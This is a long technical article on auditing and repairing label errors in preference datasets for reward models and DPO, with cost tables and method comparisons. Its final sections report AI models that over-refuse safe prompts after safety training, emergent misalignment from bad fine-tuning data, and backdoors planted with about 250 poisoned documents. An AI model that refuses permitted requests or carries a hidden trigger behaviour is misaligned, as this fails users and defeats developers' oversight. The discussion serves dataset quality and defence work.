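Reversed labels may not be the main problem that cleaning fixed in PKU-SafeRLHF. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab to search five datasets for mislabelled answers, and it flagged only 1.44 percent of those in PKU-SafeRLHF, the lowest share of the five. The dataset's prompts invite harm, so both answers in a pair may be bad. Removing such a pair also keeps the model from learning to imitate its chosen answer during SFT.

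### A small subset against the cleaned dataset

The two tagging methods allow a rare direct comparison between a small subset and a cleaned full dataset. The 6,000 prompts they keep are 4 percent of HH-RLHF's training data, 8 percent of PKU-SafeRLHF's and 11 percent of UltraFeedback's. HelpSteer2 has only 8,677 training pairs, so the subset is 69 percent of its data and provides little evidence about small sets.

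The small subsets beat the full uncleaned data on average reward on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but the cleaned full data did better still. On UltraFeedback, the subsets scored lower than the uncleaned data. The subset with many tags had the higher win-tie rate on two of the three datasets, at 76 percent against 70.5 on HH-RLHF and 78 percent against 77 on PKU-SafeRLHF. With 200 prompts, both leads are too small to mean much.

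The cleaned full data also performed better when Yeh and Li changed the algorithm or the model. On the three large datasets, majority removal gave a higher reward than the subset with many tags in 29 of 36 combinations. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, training on the subset of HH-RLHF reduced the reward from 5.626 to 4.382, while cleaning the full dataset raised it to 6.287.

This is evidence for a machine audit over a machine-chosen subset. It does not show how an expert-verified set would compare, because nobody checked the labels of the 6,000 prompts. The benchmark also did not include a random subset of the same size, so some of the subsets' success may come from training on less data.

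### The cost of checking 100,000 pairs

Majority voting is the most successful method and one of the cheapest. Scoring all 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs with the six reward models took less than six hours on four chips. At $3 per chip-hour, 100,000 pairs would cost at most about $45. Yeh and Li put the cost of the GPT-4o check at about $350 for HH-RLHF.

An LLM judge can now cost much less or much more than that. The table assumes 2,000 input tokens per pair, for the instructions, prompt and both answers. The judge outputs either 20 tokens of scores or 500 tokens of reasoning and scores. The Claude prices come from Finout's *Anthropic API Pricing at a Glance (2026)* (2026), and the GPT-5.6 Luna price comes from *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum.

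| Judge | Price per million tokens, input and output | 100,000 pairs, scores only | 100,000 pairs, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 and $0.50 | $21 | $45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 and $1.20 | $42 | $100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 and $10 | $420 | $900 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 and $50 | $2,100 | $4,500 |

Judging each pair twice, with the answers in both orders, doubles these figures. Anthropic's rate card lists batch processing at half price, so using it for requests that can wait brings them back down.

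Detailed guidelines are affordable too. Sending 5,000 tokens of guidelines with every pair would add $5,000 to the Fable bill at the normal input price. But Anthropic charges only $0.25 per million tokens for text stored from an earlier request, which reduces the extra cost to about $125.

A human pass over 100,000 pairs costs $50,000 at $0.50 a pair, but that price assumes fairly quick judgements. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to compare two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. At that speed, 100,000 pairs would take about 11,600 hours and cost about $98,000 at the $8.40 an hour implied by Liu and colleagues' figures, or $1.5 million for professionals at $129 an hour.

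A team that does pay people to read everything should also ask them to mark the passages they like and dislike. This took the same annotators 455 seconds, only 9 percent longer than choosing alone. Each disliked passage provided material for another training pair, so one comparison yielded an average of about ten pairs.

By the break-even rule, an automated check that costs a twentieth of a cent is worth paying for at almost any error rate, so the checker's mistakes matter far more than its price. The cheapest way to find out whether those mistakes outweigh its corrections is to train on both the original and the cleaned dataset and compare the results. Each DPO run costs less than $100 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

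### Training on the errors instead

The damage from label errors is easy to miss if a team tracks only reward model accuracy. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping some of its labels. Swapping 10 percent reduced accuracy by only 0.9 points, but the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. Swapping 16 percent of the labels halved the gap for one model, and swapping 33 percent halved it for another. Instead of correcting the errors, a team can also change how the model learns from them.

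Ordinary DPO tolerates a few random labeling errors but gets much worse as they increase. In *TUR-DPO* (2026), its win rate on school mathematics problems fell from 58.7 percent with the original labels to 56.2 percent when 10 percent were flipped, 47.6 percent at 20 percent and 42.1 percent at 30 percent. Training with a loss that gives less weight to uncertain pairs produced a win rate of 62.8 percent on the original labels and 55.9 percent with 20 percent flipped. The latter is 8.3 points better than ordinary DPO with the same share of flipped labels, but 2.8 points worse than ordinary DPO on the original labels.

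*PORT* (2026) divides the noise-tolerant versions of DPO into those that smooth the labels, filter out suspect pairs or reweight them. Robust DPO, the version that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues analysed, goes further than smoothing and subtracts the expected effect of the errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it when the noise rate e is known, and gives the formula:

robust loss = [(1 − e) × loss with the given label − e × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2e)

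If 20 percent of the labels are wrong, the corrected loss gives the loss for the given label a weight of 1.33 and the loss for the reversed label a weight of −0.33. Averaged over random errors, the sum equals the loss on correct labels. Auditing a sample can provide an estimate of the error rate. The subtraction also amplifies chance variation, so training still needs more noisy pairs than clean ones to learn the same thing.

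Robust DPO was no substitute for cleaning in PrefCleanBench. On uncleaned data, its reward was lower than ordinary DPO's on all four datasets, for example 4.240 against 6.001 on HH-RLHF. Majority removal raised its reward on every dataset, but it still fell short of ordinary DPO on uncleaned data. Yeh and Li list only one set of training settings for all the algorithms, and robust DPO might do better with settings chosen for it.

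PLC-DPO, a method from Cho and colleagues that keeps, reverses or neutralises labels during training, has stronger results. Its win rate against ordinary DPO averaged 60.5 percent but varied widely between datasets. It won 74.3 percent of comparisons on HH-Golden, a version of HH-RLHF with better preferred answers, and 60.7 percent on UltraFeedback. On Nectar and ORPO-mix, which were already fairly clean, it won 50.6 and 50.2 percent, which is no real gain. When Cho and colleagues flipped 30 percent of the labels in those two datasets, its win rate rose to 72.3 and 69.5 percent against DPO trained on the same flipped labels.

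A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PLC-DPO on data with 30 percent of the labels flipped still won 61.9 percent of comparisons against ordinary DPO trained on the original labels. The test used only 80 prompts, and the reward model that judged it may have overstated PLC-DPO's advantage. In a separate check on a larger model trained without added noise, the reward model gave PLC-DPO a win rate of 76.9 percent on the same prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 61.3 percent.

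PLC-DPO's corrections are far from exact. With 20 percent of the labels flipped, it gave the "reverse this label" option an average weight of 0.47 on the flipped pairs and 0.20 on the others, so it partly reverses many correct labels. But it adds almost no compute. A run of 110 training steps took 377 seconds with PLC-DPO and 378 with ordinary DPO.

Four other noise-tolerant methods in the same tests, Dr.DPO, γ-PO, RE-PO and ROPO, did little or no better than ordinary DPO, with average win rates against it of 46.7 to 50.3 percent. ROPO did well on heavily corrupted labels but won only 26 percent of comparisons on clean Nectar data, so a team that chose it without measuring the noise in its data could end up with a much worse model. The runner-up, at 55.5 percent, is called rDPO, but it may not be the robust DPO described above, because Cho and colleagues cite a paper on correcting for answer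 length as its source.

Nearly all of these tests flip labels at random, the kind of error the methods handle best. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) instead flipped HH-RLHF labels according to answer length, to create a bias towards shorter answers. Once the bias affected at least 20 percent of the labels, Dr.DPO did worse than ordinary DPO. The performance of GAPO, a method that does not model the noise, declined gradually and remained better than both.

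## Can a small verified set be used to repair the rest?

Model-only cleaning can't correct a mistake that all the models share, because nothing in the process contradicts it. To provide an outside reference, a team can have people verify a few thousand of its 100,000 pairs and use those to guide the relabelling of the rest. The largest test of this idea is Skywork-Reward-V2, for which Liu and colleagues collected 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million.

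### From gold labels to silver ones

The pairs came from more than 40 sources, and over 99 percent had prompts or answers written by models. In the first stage of the work, people verified "gold" pairs and language models labelled "silver" ones, for a total of roughly a million pairs over eight rounds. Each round had four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the silver pairs and test it on the gold pairs.
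2. For gold pairs that the reward model misjudges or is unsure about, retrieve similar pairs from the unverified pool.
3. For each retrieved pair, find up to eight similar gold pairs and put them in the LLM judges' prompt as worked examples.
4. Have several LLM judges label the pair several times each, and combine their votes.

The number of pairs retrieved in step 2, k, depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the verified label:

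k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

A gold pair that the reward model gets wrong therefore brings in eight new pairs, while one that it gets right with 90 percent confidence brings in one. This concentrates the labelling on the kinds of pair on which the reward model performs poorly.

The second stage involved no people. Liu and colleagues trained a gold reward model on all the human-verified pairs and used it alongside the best reward model from the first stage. They kept a pair if the gold reward model agreed with its label and either the first-stage model or the LLM judges did too. To save money, they sent a pair to the judges only if the first-stage model disagreed with its label.

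An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the resulting 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with the new reward model also produced a better language model, which higher benchmark scores don't guarantee. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks when trained with the new reward model and 34.4 when trained with an older 27-billion-parameter one.

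### How much of the gain came from people?

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of each part of the process over a single round. Filtering new pairs with LLM judges alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, which could be due to chance. Human curation improved it by 2.3 points, and giving the judges similar gold pairs as examples added another 0.9, for a total gain of 3.2 points from the full checking protocol.

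The gap widened over the eight rounds. The table shows average benchmark scores from an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs.

| Round | No curation | Models only | People and models | People and models, with rejected labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| 5 | 72.5 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 82.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

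Curation by models alone took seven rounds to pass the score that people and models together had reached after one.

Flipping the rejected labels, which usually did harm in PrefCleanBench, added 4 points here, but only 0.3 without human guidance. When people checked a sample of the flips, they agreed with 92 percent of those chosen by the two new reward models, but with only 57 to 61 percent of those chosen by older ones. Adding flipped pairs to the final training set raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. Liu and colleagues call this version experimental because they lacked the resources to examine the flipped pairs closely.

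Quality also mattered much more than quantity in these results. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs had brought almost no improvement, whereas training on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8 percent of the 16 million, beat the previous best open model. But those 290,000 pairs came from the full curation process, which used all the gold labels and trained reward models. A team that curates only 290,000 pairs with a much smaller gold set may not get the same result.

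Human labels probably add most on questions of taste. Liu and colleagues combined all their LLM judges into one and compared it with their best reward model. The combined judge scored higher on a benchmark of objectively correct answers (89.6 against 87.2) but lower on a benchmark of real users' preferences (75.7 against 79.8). However, the annotators had prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs because ambiguous ones were hard to settle. A team with today's stronger judges could reasonably have them label more of the objective pairs.

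### Dividing a $50,000 budget

Liu and colleagues give a simple formula for the cost of such a project:

budget = gold pairs × human price + silver pairs × guided-model price + automatic pairs × bulk price

They work out two ways to spend $50,000, using their planning prices of $0.50 per gold pair, $0.05 per silver pair and $0.01 per automatic pair. The first buys 100,000 gold pairs. The second spends $25,000 on 50,000 gold pairs and the other $25,000 on 500,000 silver pairs and several million automatic ones. But the silver pairs alone would cost $25,000, which leaves nothing for the automatic ones. The table assumes that "several million" means three million and adds a version that fits the budget.

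| Plan | Gold | Silver | Automatic | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gold | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | $50,000 |
| Mixed, as published | 50,000 | 500,000 | 3,000,000 | $80,000 |
| Mixed, corrected | 50,000 | 300,000 | 1,000,000 | $50,000 |

The corrected plan still yields 1.35 million pairs, in line with the published estimate of more than a million. The formula leaves out the cost of writing guidelines and of retraining the reward model in every round. Liu and colleagues suggest ending the project when another million curated pairs raises the benchmark average by less than about 0.3 points.

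It is unclear how many gold pairs Liu and colleagues used. They write that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification, and that human effort covered "a couple percent" of the final training pool. That fits a number near 500,000, which is 1.9 percent of 26 million. But at the reported pace of about 2,500 labels a week, nine months of work produces only about 100,000 labels, or 0.4 percent. Annotators worked faster on objective pairs that a language model had checked in advance, but the weekly average should already reflect that. For planning, 100,000 is the safer figure, and it matches their advice that roughly that many gold pairs are enough.

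Smaller projects can use the same approach. For the running example of 100,000 pairs, 10,000 gold labels and 90,000 silver ones would cost $9,500, compared with $50,000 for a full human pass. If the silver labels were as accurate as those Liu and colleagues measured, and there were three objective pairs for every subjective one, as in the Skywork data, about 9 percent of the silver labels would be wrong. By the clean-equivalent formula, the whole dataset would then be worth about 70,000 clean pairs.

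That looks like worse value than removing the pairs that a free judge disputes, which gave 60,000 clean-equivalent pairs when the judge erred on 15 percent. The formula treats all errors as random, though, and the eight-round comparison suggests that human guidance corrects mistakes that models share. But Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of their silver labels when they had a much larger gold set to draw examples from. With only 10,000 gold pairs, the closest examples would often be less relevant.

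### Estimating how far to trust each label

A verified set can also help a team train on its noisy labels without replacing them. Robust DPO corrects for errors using one error rate for the whole dataset, even though labels on close calls are wrong far more often than labels on clear cases. CleanRM, which Pan and colleagues published in October 2026, uses a few verified labels to estimate separate error rates for each item.

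CleanRM works on single answers labelled good or bad, not on pairs, because products can collect such labels from clicks and likes. For each answer, a small network estimates μ, the chance that a good answer of this kind gets a bad label, and ν, the chance that a bad one gets a good label. If r is 1 for a good label and 0 for a bad one, the estimated true label is:

estimated true label = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

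The network learns its estimates by making these corrected labels resemble the verified ones. It compares the two sets using optimal transport, which measures how far one collection of points would have to move to match another. Each point combines an answer's content with its label, so labels are compared across similar answers. If answers of a certain kind are usually labeled good but the verified examples of that kind are mostly bad, the network can reduce the distance by raising ν for those answers.

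The reward model then trains on a corrected loss. For an answer labelled good, it is:

corrected loss = [(1 − ν) × loss if good − μ × loss if bad] / (1 − μ − ν)

When both error rates are 2 percent, the weights are 1.02 and −0.02, so the correction barely changes training. When both are 30 percent, the weights are 1.75 and −0.75. Pan and colleagues proved that, on average, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels if the estimated error rates are right.

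The CleanRM experiments treated the existing labels in three datasets as correct, set aside 5 percent as the verified set and added simulated errors to the rest. These errors were more likely on some answers than on others. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the correct labels that each reward model explained. A negative R² means the model's predictions were worse than always predicting the average.

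| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM, best without verified labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef, best rival with verified labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all items | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Having verified labels was not enough. Six of the eight rival methods that used verified labels did worse on every dataset than SelectiveRM, which used none. Most of CleanRM's advantage came from estimating an error rate for each item, since the version with a single rate did much worse.

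When Pan and colleagues varied CleanRM's verified set from 1 to 5 percent of the UltraFeedback training data, the improvement levelled off at about 3 percent. Extra verified labels hardly mattered when 5 percent of the other labels were wrong, but they clearly helped at 15 percent. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they made little difference once the error rate reached 20 percent. Verifying 3 percent of 100,000 labels would cost $1,500 at $0.50 each, or about $32,000 if professionals did the work.

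The better reward model also produced safer language models. In tests with prompts designed to break safety training, Qwen3-8B's safety score rose from 0.665 with the uncorrected reward model to 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM.

Real annotation errors may be harder to correct. Pan and colleagues used a reward model's predictions to decide which labels to corrupt, so another model of the same kind could probably learn the pattern fairly easily. Their "correct" labels also contain the original annotators' mistakes. The method does not yet handle preference pairs, so a team that trains with DPO cannot use it directly.

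### From 500 labels to 50,000

Galatolo and Beloucif's method, published in August 2026, needs even fewer human labels, because a probe trained on 500 pairs labels all the others. The probe is a linear classifier that uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Galatolo and Beloucif ran each answer in the 500 pairs through the model with its prompt and recorded the activations at the last token, in three layers just past the middle. They then trained the probe to separate chosen answers from rejected ones. In each new pair, it labels the higher-scoring answer "chosen".

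Training the probe takes less than a minute on one GPU. Labelling the other pairs added about 70 percent to the training time, though a more efficient implementation could avoid nearly all of that extra time.

Activations are useful because they can contain information about quality that a small model's own judgments don't reflect. When asked which answer was better, Qwen 3 0.6B did no better than chance on HH-RLHF, Nectar and UltraFeedback, but a probe of the same model matched 58, 75 and 62 percent of the labels, respectively. With the same 500 labeled pairs, fine-tuning the model as a classifier worked better than the probe on Nectar, at 86 percent, but worse on the other two datasets.

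On an equal budget, using a small set of labels to label more data usually worked better than training on the small set directly. Galatolo and Beloucif compared DPO on 50,000 HH-RLHF pairs labelled by a probe with DPO on the original 500. For the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, the version trained on the probe's labels won 47 percent of comparisons and lost 29 percent. The two versions were almost level for a 4-billion-parameter model, and training on the original 500 labels worked slightly better for the smallest model.

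The advantage disappears once a team can afford between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels. The method therefore saves only $250 to $1,000 at $0.50 a label, but about $5,400 to $21,500 with professionals at $10.75 a label. The probe makes most sense when qualified annotators are expensive or scarce, such as when adapting a model to a small community whose preferences LLM judges do not reflect.

Galatolo and Beloucif found that IPO, a variant of DPO designed to avoid overfitting, was least affected by the probe's errors. With IPO, training on probe-labelled data sometimes even beat training on 50,000 original labels. But in all ten tests on Nectar and UltraFeedback, models trained with IPO on the probe's labels lost more comparisons than they won against models trained on *random* labels. The good results with IPO are therefore weak evidence that the probe's labels were accurate, and the DPO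 results are a better guide.

### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

Unlike the probe method and CleanRM, *RLTHF* depends on choosing which items people verify. It sends them the pairs that a model has probably mislabelled. GPT-4o first labels the whole dataset. The researchers then train a reward model on those labels and rank the pairs by reward margin, since GPT-4o's mistakes are most likely among those with small or negative margins.

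The method automatically flips the labels with the most negative margins, and people label the pairs ranked next to them. The next reward model trains on the human labels and the high-margin pairs, leaving out many of the doubtful ones. After several rounds, the final reward model labels the full dataset.

On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7 percent accurate. With human labels for 6 percent of the dataset, the reward model reached 89.6 percent on held-out pairs. On TL;DR, accuracy rose from 78.8 to 88.0 percent with human labels for 7 percent of the data. Retraining on the fully relabelled datasets raised accuracy to 91.8 percent on HH-RLHF and 89.6 percent on TL;DR.

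Accuracy rose by 15 points because the reward model applied what it learned from the human corrections to similar pairs. The corrections alone could not have produced these gains. People checking a random 6 percent of HH-RLHF would have corrected only about 1.5 percent of the labels, or 6 percent if every pair they checked had been wrong.

This works only if the human labels get extra weight, so the standard version repeats each one four times in the training data. Without this repetition and without removing the doubtful pairs, five rounds of human labelling raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0 to 75.8 percent, because the few corrected labels had too little influence among so many wrong ones. The full method reached 87.7 percent. Repeating the labels eight times gave worse results than repeating them four times, probably because the reward model overfitted to them.

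Splitting the labelling into rounds improved accuracy by up to 4.2 points over doing it all at once, but very small batches brought no clear benefit. *RLTHF* recommends about two rounds, which is practical for human annotators, unlike methods that need hundreds of sequential batches.

Language models trained with DPO on the repaired labels consistently did slightly better than those trained on human labels. On HH-RLHF, the win rate against the starting model was 58.1 percent with repaired labels, 55.7 percent with human labels, and 49.2 percent with GPT-4o's labels alone. Having humans label 6 percent of 100,000 pairs would cost $3,000 at $0.50 per label, plus the cost of the LLM judge.

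The true cost could be higher, because the experiments used the datasets' existing labels instead of hiring annotators. Real annotators would receive the hardest pairs, which take longer to judge and produce more disagreement. The 91.8 percent accuracy is also surprisingly high, given that the models Song and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF matched fewer than 70 percent of its test labels. The held-out pairs for *RLTHF* were probably cleaner or easier than the full test set.

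The value of correcting a label depends on how much the correction would change training, as well as on how likely the label is to be wrong. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) studies reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a model's own answers stand in for missing correct ones. Wrong stand-ins were the main cause of training collapse. The paper compares several ways of choosing which wrong stand-ins to correct on a limited budget. Training avoided collapse only when the corrections went to those that would change the training signal most. Since the correct answers aren't known in advance, the method trains one classifier to predict which stand-ins are unreliable and another to predict how much each correction would matter.

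Random selection is still useful in such systems. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) proposes a rule for choosing which comparisons of language models people should label. It uses an LLM judge's estimates to help set each comparison's probability of selection, so that the available human labels make the final ranking as precise as possible. Every comparison keeps at least a small chance of selection. The rule is meant for evaluation, but keeping this minimum chance would also help in training, because it lets people find errors in the judge's high-confidence judgments.

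### How mistakes in the verified set spread

When a team repairs a dataset from a few verified labels, each of those labels influences many others.

| Method | Verified labels | Other labels they influence | Others per verified label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | About 100,000 | About 26 million | 260 |
| Probe | 500 | About 50,000 | 100 |
| CleanRM | 5% of the data | 95% | 19 |
| RLTHF | 6% of the data | 94% | 16 |

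Suppose experts verify 5,000 of 100,000 pairs and, in 4 percent of those they verify, prefer an answer with impressive but invented citations. The verified set then has 200 wrong labels, and if a judge or reward model learns the same preference, it will produce about 3,800 more in the rest of the dataset. Random mistakes do less damage. For example, the probe learned something useful from 500 unverified HH-RLHF labels, of which roughly 100 were probably wrong.

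Some designs amplify even isolated mistakes. In the Skywork process, one wrong gold pair can appear as a worked example whenever the judges label something similar. RLTHF repeats each human label four times, including the wrong ones.

Gaps in the verified set also affect the rest of the data. The Skywork retrieval step finds pairs that resemble the gold pairs the reward model gets wrong. If the gold pairs include no tax questions, the reward model's mistakes on tax questions go undetected and don't prompt a search for more. The judges will still receive the most similar gold pairs available, even if those pairs are unhelpful. CleanRM's theoretical guarantee has a related limit, because it assumes that the verified set includes both good and bad examples of every kind of answer.

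The Skywork gold set probably has such gaps. More than 95 percent of the full dataset is in English and about 2.5 percent is in Chinese, which leaves very little for other languages. Annotators also prioritized uncontroversial pairs and followed fixed criteria. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences, and that not all of the 14 million pairs they discarded were wrong or useless.

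Ordinary tests can miss these problems, especially when the verified set is also the test set. A reward model that has learned the experts' mistakes will score well against labels that contain the same mistakes. Poor labels can also introduce a new bias. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half the labels were swapped, a change that leaves no preference to learn. A gold reward model trained on poor labels for some subject might therefore favour longer answers there and keep the pairs in which the longer answer won.

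Adding more LLM judges offers limited protection. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that a large panel can amount to only a few independent votes when its members make the same errors. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how quickly this happens:

effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × correlation between their errors)

Liu and colleagues began with nine models as judges. If the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the nine would count as 1.8 independent judges, and 32 would count as only 1.9.

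Outside benchmarks are a better check, and Skywork-Reward-V2's large gains on seven of them suggest that its gold labels were mostly sound. But models or automatic procedures produced most of those benchmarks' labels, so Liu and colleagues also compared their best 8-billion-parameter model with human judgements on a private test set. It agreed with people 81.2 percent of the time, against 74.3 percent for GPT-4o. The same team built that test, so it may have the same flaws as the gold set.

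A team can check for inherited mistakes by having people who did not work on the verified set audit a sample of the repaired pairs. They should take a separate sample of the pairs least similar to any verified one, because the repair had the least relevant evidence for those. It also makes sense to have a second person read the verified pairs. This would cost $2,500 for 5,000 pairs, and each mistake caught could prevent about 19 more.

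## Which errors can only a full audit find?

A dataset can be accurate on average and still contain a few items that do serious harm. Suppose 50 of the team's 100,000 pairs reward dangerous answers and every other label is right. The noise rate is 0.05 percent, and by the clean-equivalent formula the dataset is equivalent to 99,800 clean pairs. The result would be the same if the 50 errors were slightly dull summaries marked "chosen", because the formula depends only on the share of labels that are wrong.

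### What a random sample misses

If experts read 300 random pairs and find no bad ones, up to 1 percent of the dataset could still be bad, since at that rate a sample of 300 comes up clean about 5 percent of the time. For any clean sample of n items, the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is roughly:

highest plausible rate = 3 / n

A dataset of 100,000 pairs in which 1 percent are bad contains 1,000 bad pairs. The table shows the chance that a random sample from such a dataset contains none of them.

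| Bad pairs among 100,000 | Sample of 400 | Sample of 1,000 | Sample of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 90% | 60% |
| 50 | 82% | 60% | 8% |
| 250 | 37% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Experts would have to read about 5,800 pairs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 50 dangerous pairs. At $10.75 per reading, this would cost $62,500 and would only confirm that the problem exists. To have the same chance of finding all 50, they would have to read about 99,900.

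Even someone who reads the whole dataset could easily miss pairs this rare, because a full-time reader who spends five minutes on each pair would see a dangerous one only about every four weeks. Having an LLM judge check every pair first is more realistic. If the judge flags 45 of the 50 dangerous pairs and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest, experts have about 2,000 pairs to read, which costs $22,000 instead of $1.1 million. Five dangerous pairs remain in the dataset, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm so few can do.

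### How much bad data does it take?

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect with wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so auditors can't assume that the errors they miss are less harmful.

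Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in datasets of 6,000. Broad misbehaviour appeared when 25 percent of the health answers were wrong, and when 75 percent of the code was insecure. A sample audit would easily detect either problem. The researchers also tracked a pattern of internal activity linked to toxic characters in the model's pretraining text. It rose substantially when only 5 percent of the data was bad, while behavioural tests still detected no broad misbehaviour. With 5 percent bad data, a sample of 400 would contain about 20 bad items, so this result doesn't justify a full audit either.

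The case for a full audit is stronger when the team wants to remove the bad items. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45 percent of its answers to test questions were then misaligned. Training on a random 5 percent of the examples, about 295, had roughly the same effect. Training on 1 percent did little unless they chose the most harmful examples and repeated them to keep the amount of training constant.

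Some examples did more harm than others, but when Paulo and colleagues removed the most harmful 20 percent, the share of misaligned answers fell only from 45 to 40 percent. The most harmful examples also differed between models, so a list of items to delete for one model only partly applies to another. These datasets contained no good advice, so the results do not show what 295 bad items would do among 100,000 good ones.

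If good data repairs the damage, a team may not need to find every bad item. Wang and colleagues further trained the model that had learned from insecure code. Training on 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 percent, and training on 120 examples of correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5 percent. Models can write such examples for almost nothing, so this repair costs far less than an audit.

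*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that the repair can be less complete than it looks. The researchers trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20 percent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary test questions. When the researchers asked it to answer the same questions in a format that resembled code, the rate was 22.3 percent. Models trained on a mix with only 5 percent insecure code also gave misaligned answers in that format.

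In another test, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of harmful fish recipes and normal recipes for other dishes. When 20 percent of the recipes were harmful, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. A team that diluted its bad data and ran only standard tests would conclude that the model was safe.

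Training on good data after the bad data worked much better than mixing the two. After 10,000 helpful conversations, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 0.41 percent of questions in the code-like format, about ten times the rate on the ordinary questions. That rate may be tolerable in a chat product, but a team can't test for the remaining misalignment unless it knows what the bad data looked like. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a 2026 paper, found that a fixed quantity of bad data was more harmful when spread over more subjects, though only in one model and on a small scale.

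### A few hundred poisoned documents

Deliberate attacks provide the clearest evidence that a tiny number of items can matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a particular phrase appears. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every size of model, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The poisoned text made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. The attack failed with 100 documents.

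The main experiments concern pretraining, so no audit of alignment data would find the poisoned documents. But Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. The models still behaved normally when the phrase was absent and scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks.

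If the number of bad items stays fixed, a random sample is less likely to include one as the dataset grows. With 250 bad items, a random sample of 1,000 has a 92 percent chance of including at least one in a dataset of 100,000, a 22 percent chance in a dataset of a million, and about a 2.5 percent chance in a dataset of 10 million.

The practical risk is uncertain. Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could join, but researchers have studied this route less than the public web. Further training on clean data gradually weakened one of the backdoors, and the researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training. In its summary, Anthropic calls the backdoors simple and the behaviours low-stakes. More complex behaviours might take more poisoned items.

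### Errors that no single item reveals

Poisoned items are individually wrong, but some faults lie in the dataset as a whole. An auditor who only checks whether each label is right can approve every pair without noticing these faults.

The safety data in Anthropic's HH-RLHF has such a fault. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues read a random 10 percent of the roughly 42,000 answers that crowdworkers had chosen as more harmless. Only 11.8 percent were what a developer would want, such as a refusal or an explanation of why the request was harmful. Another 44.5 percent were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7 percent were harmful, and the crowdworkers had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

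Most of those labels could be correct as comparisons, so auditors who check only for reversed labels would leave the bad answers in place. They could have found the problem without reading the whole dataset if they had also asked whether each chosen answer was acceptable on its own. With that check, a sample of 400 would have put the share of harmful answers between 39 and 49 percent.

The researchers then trained three small, older models on the data with SFT and DPO. All three refused many more unsafe prompts than versions trained only on the helpfulness data, but they also refused 16 to 34 percent of safe ones. One of them, GPT-2 Large, used the word "sorry" in 20 percent of its answers, up from 0.1 percent. It refused 92 percent of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, but 20 percent of those that mentioned older people.

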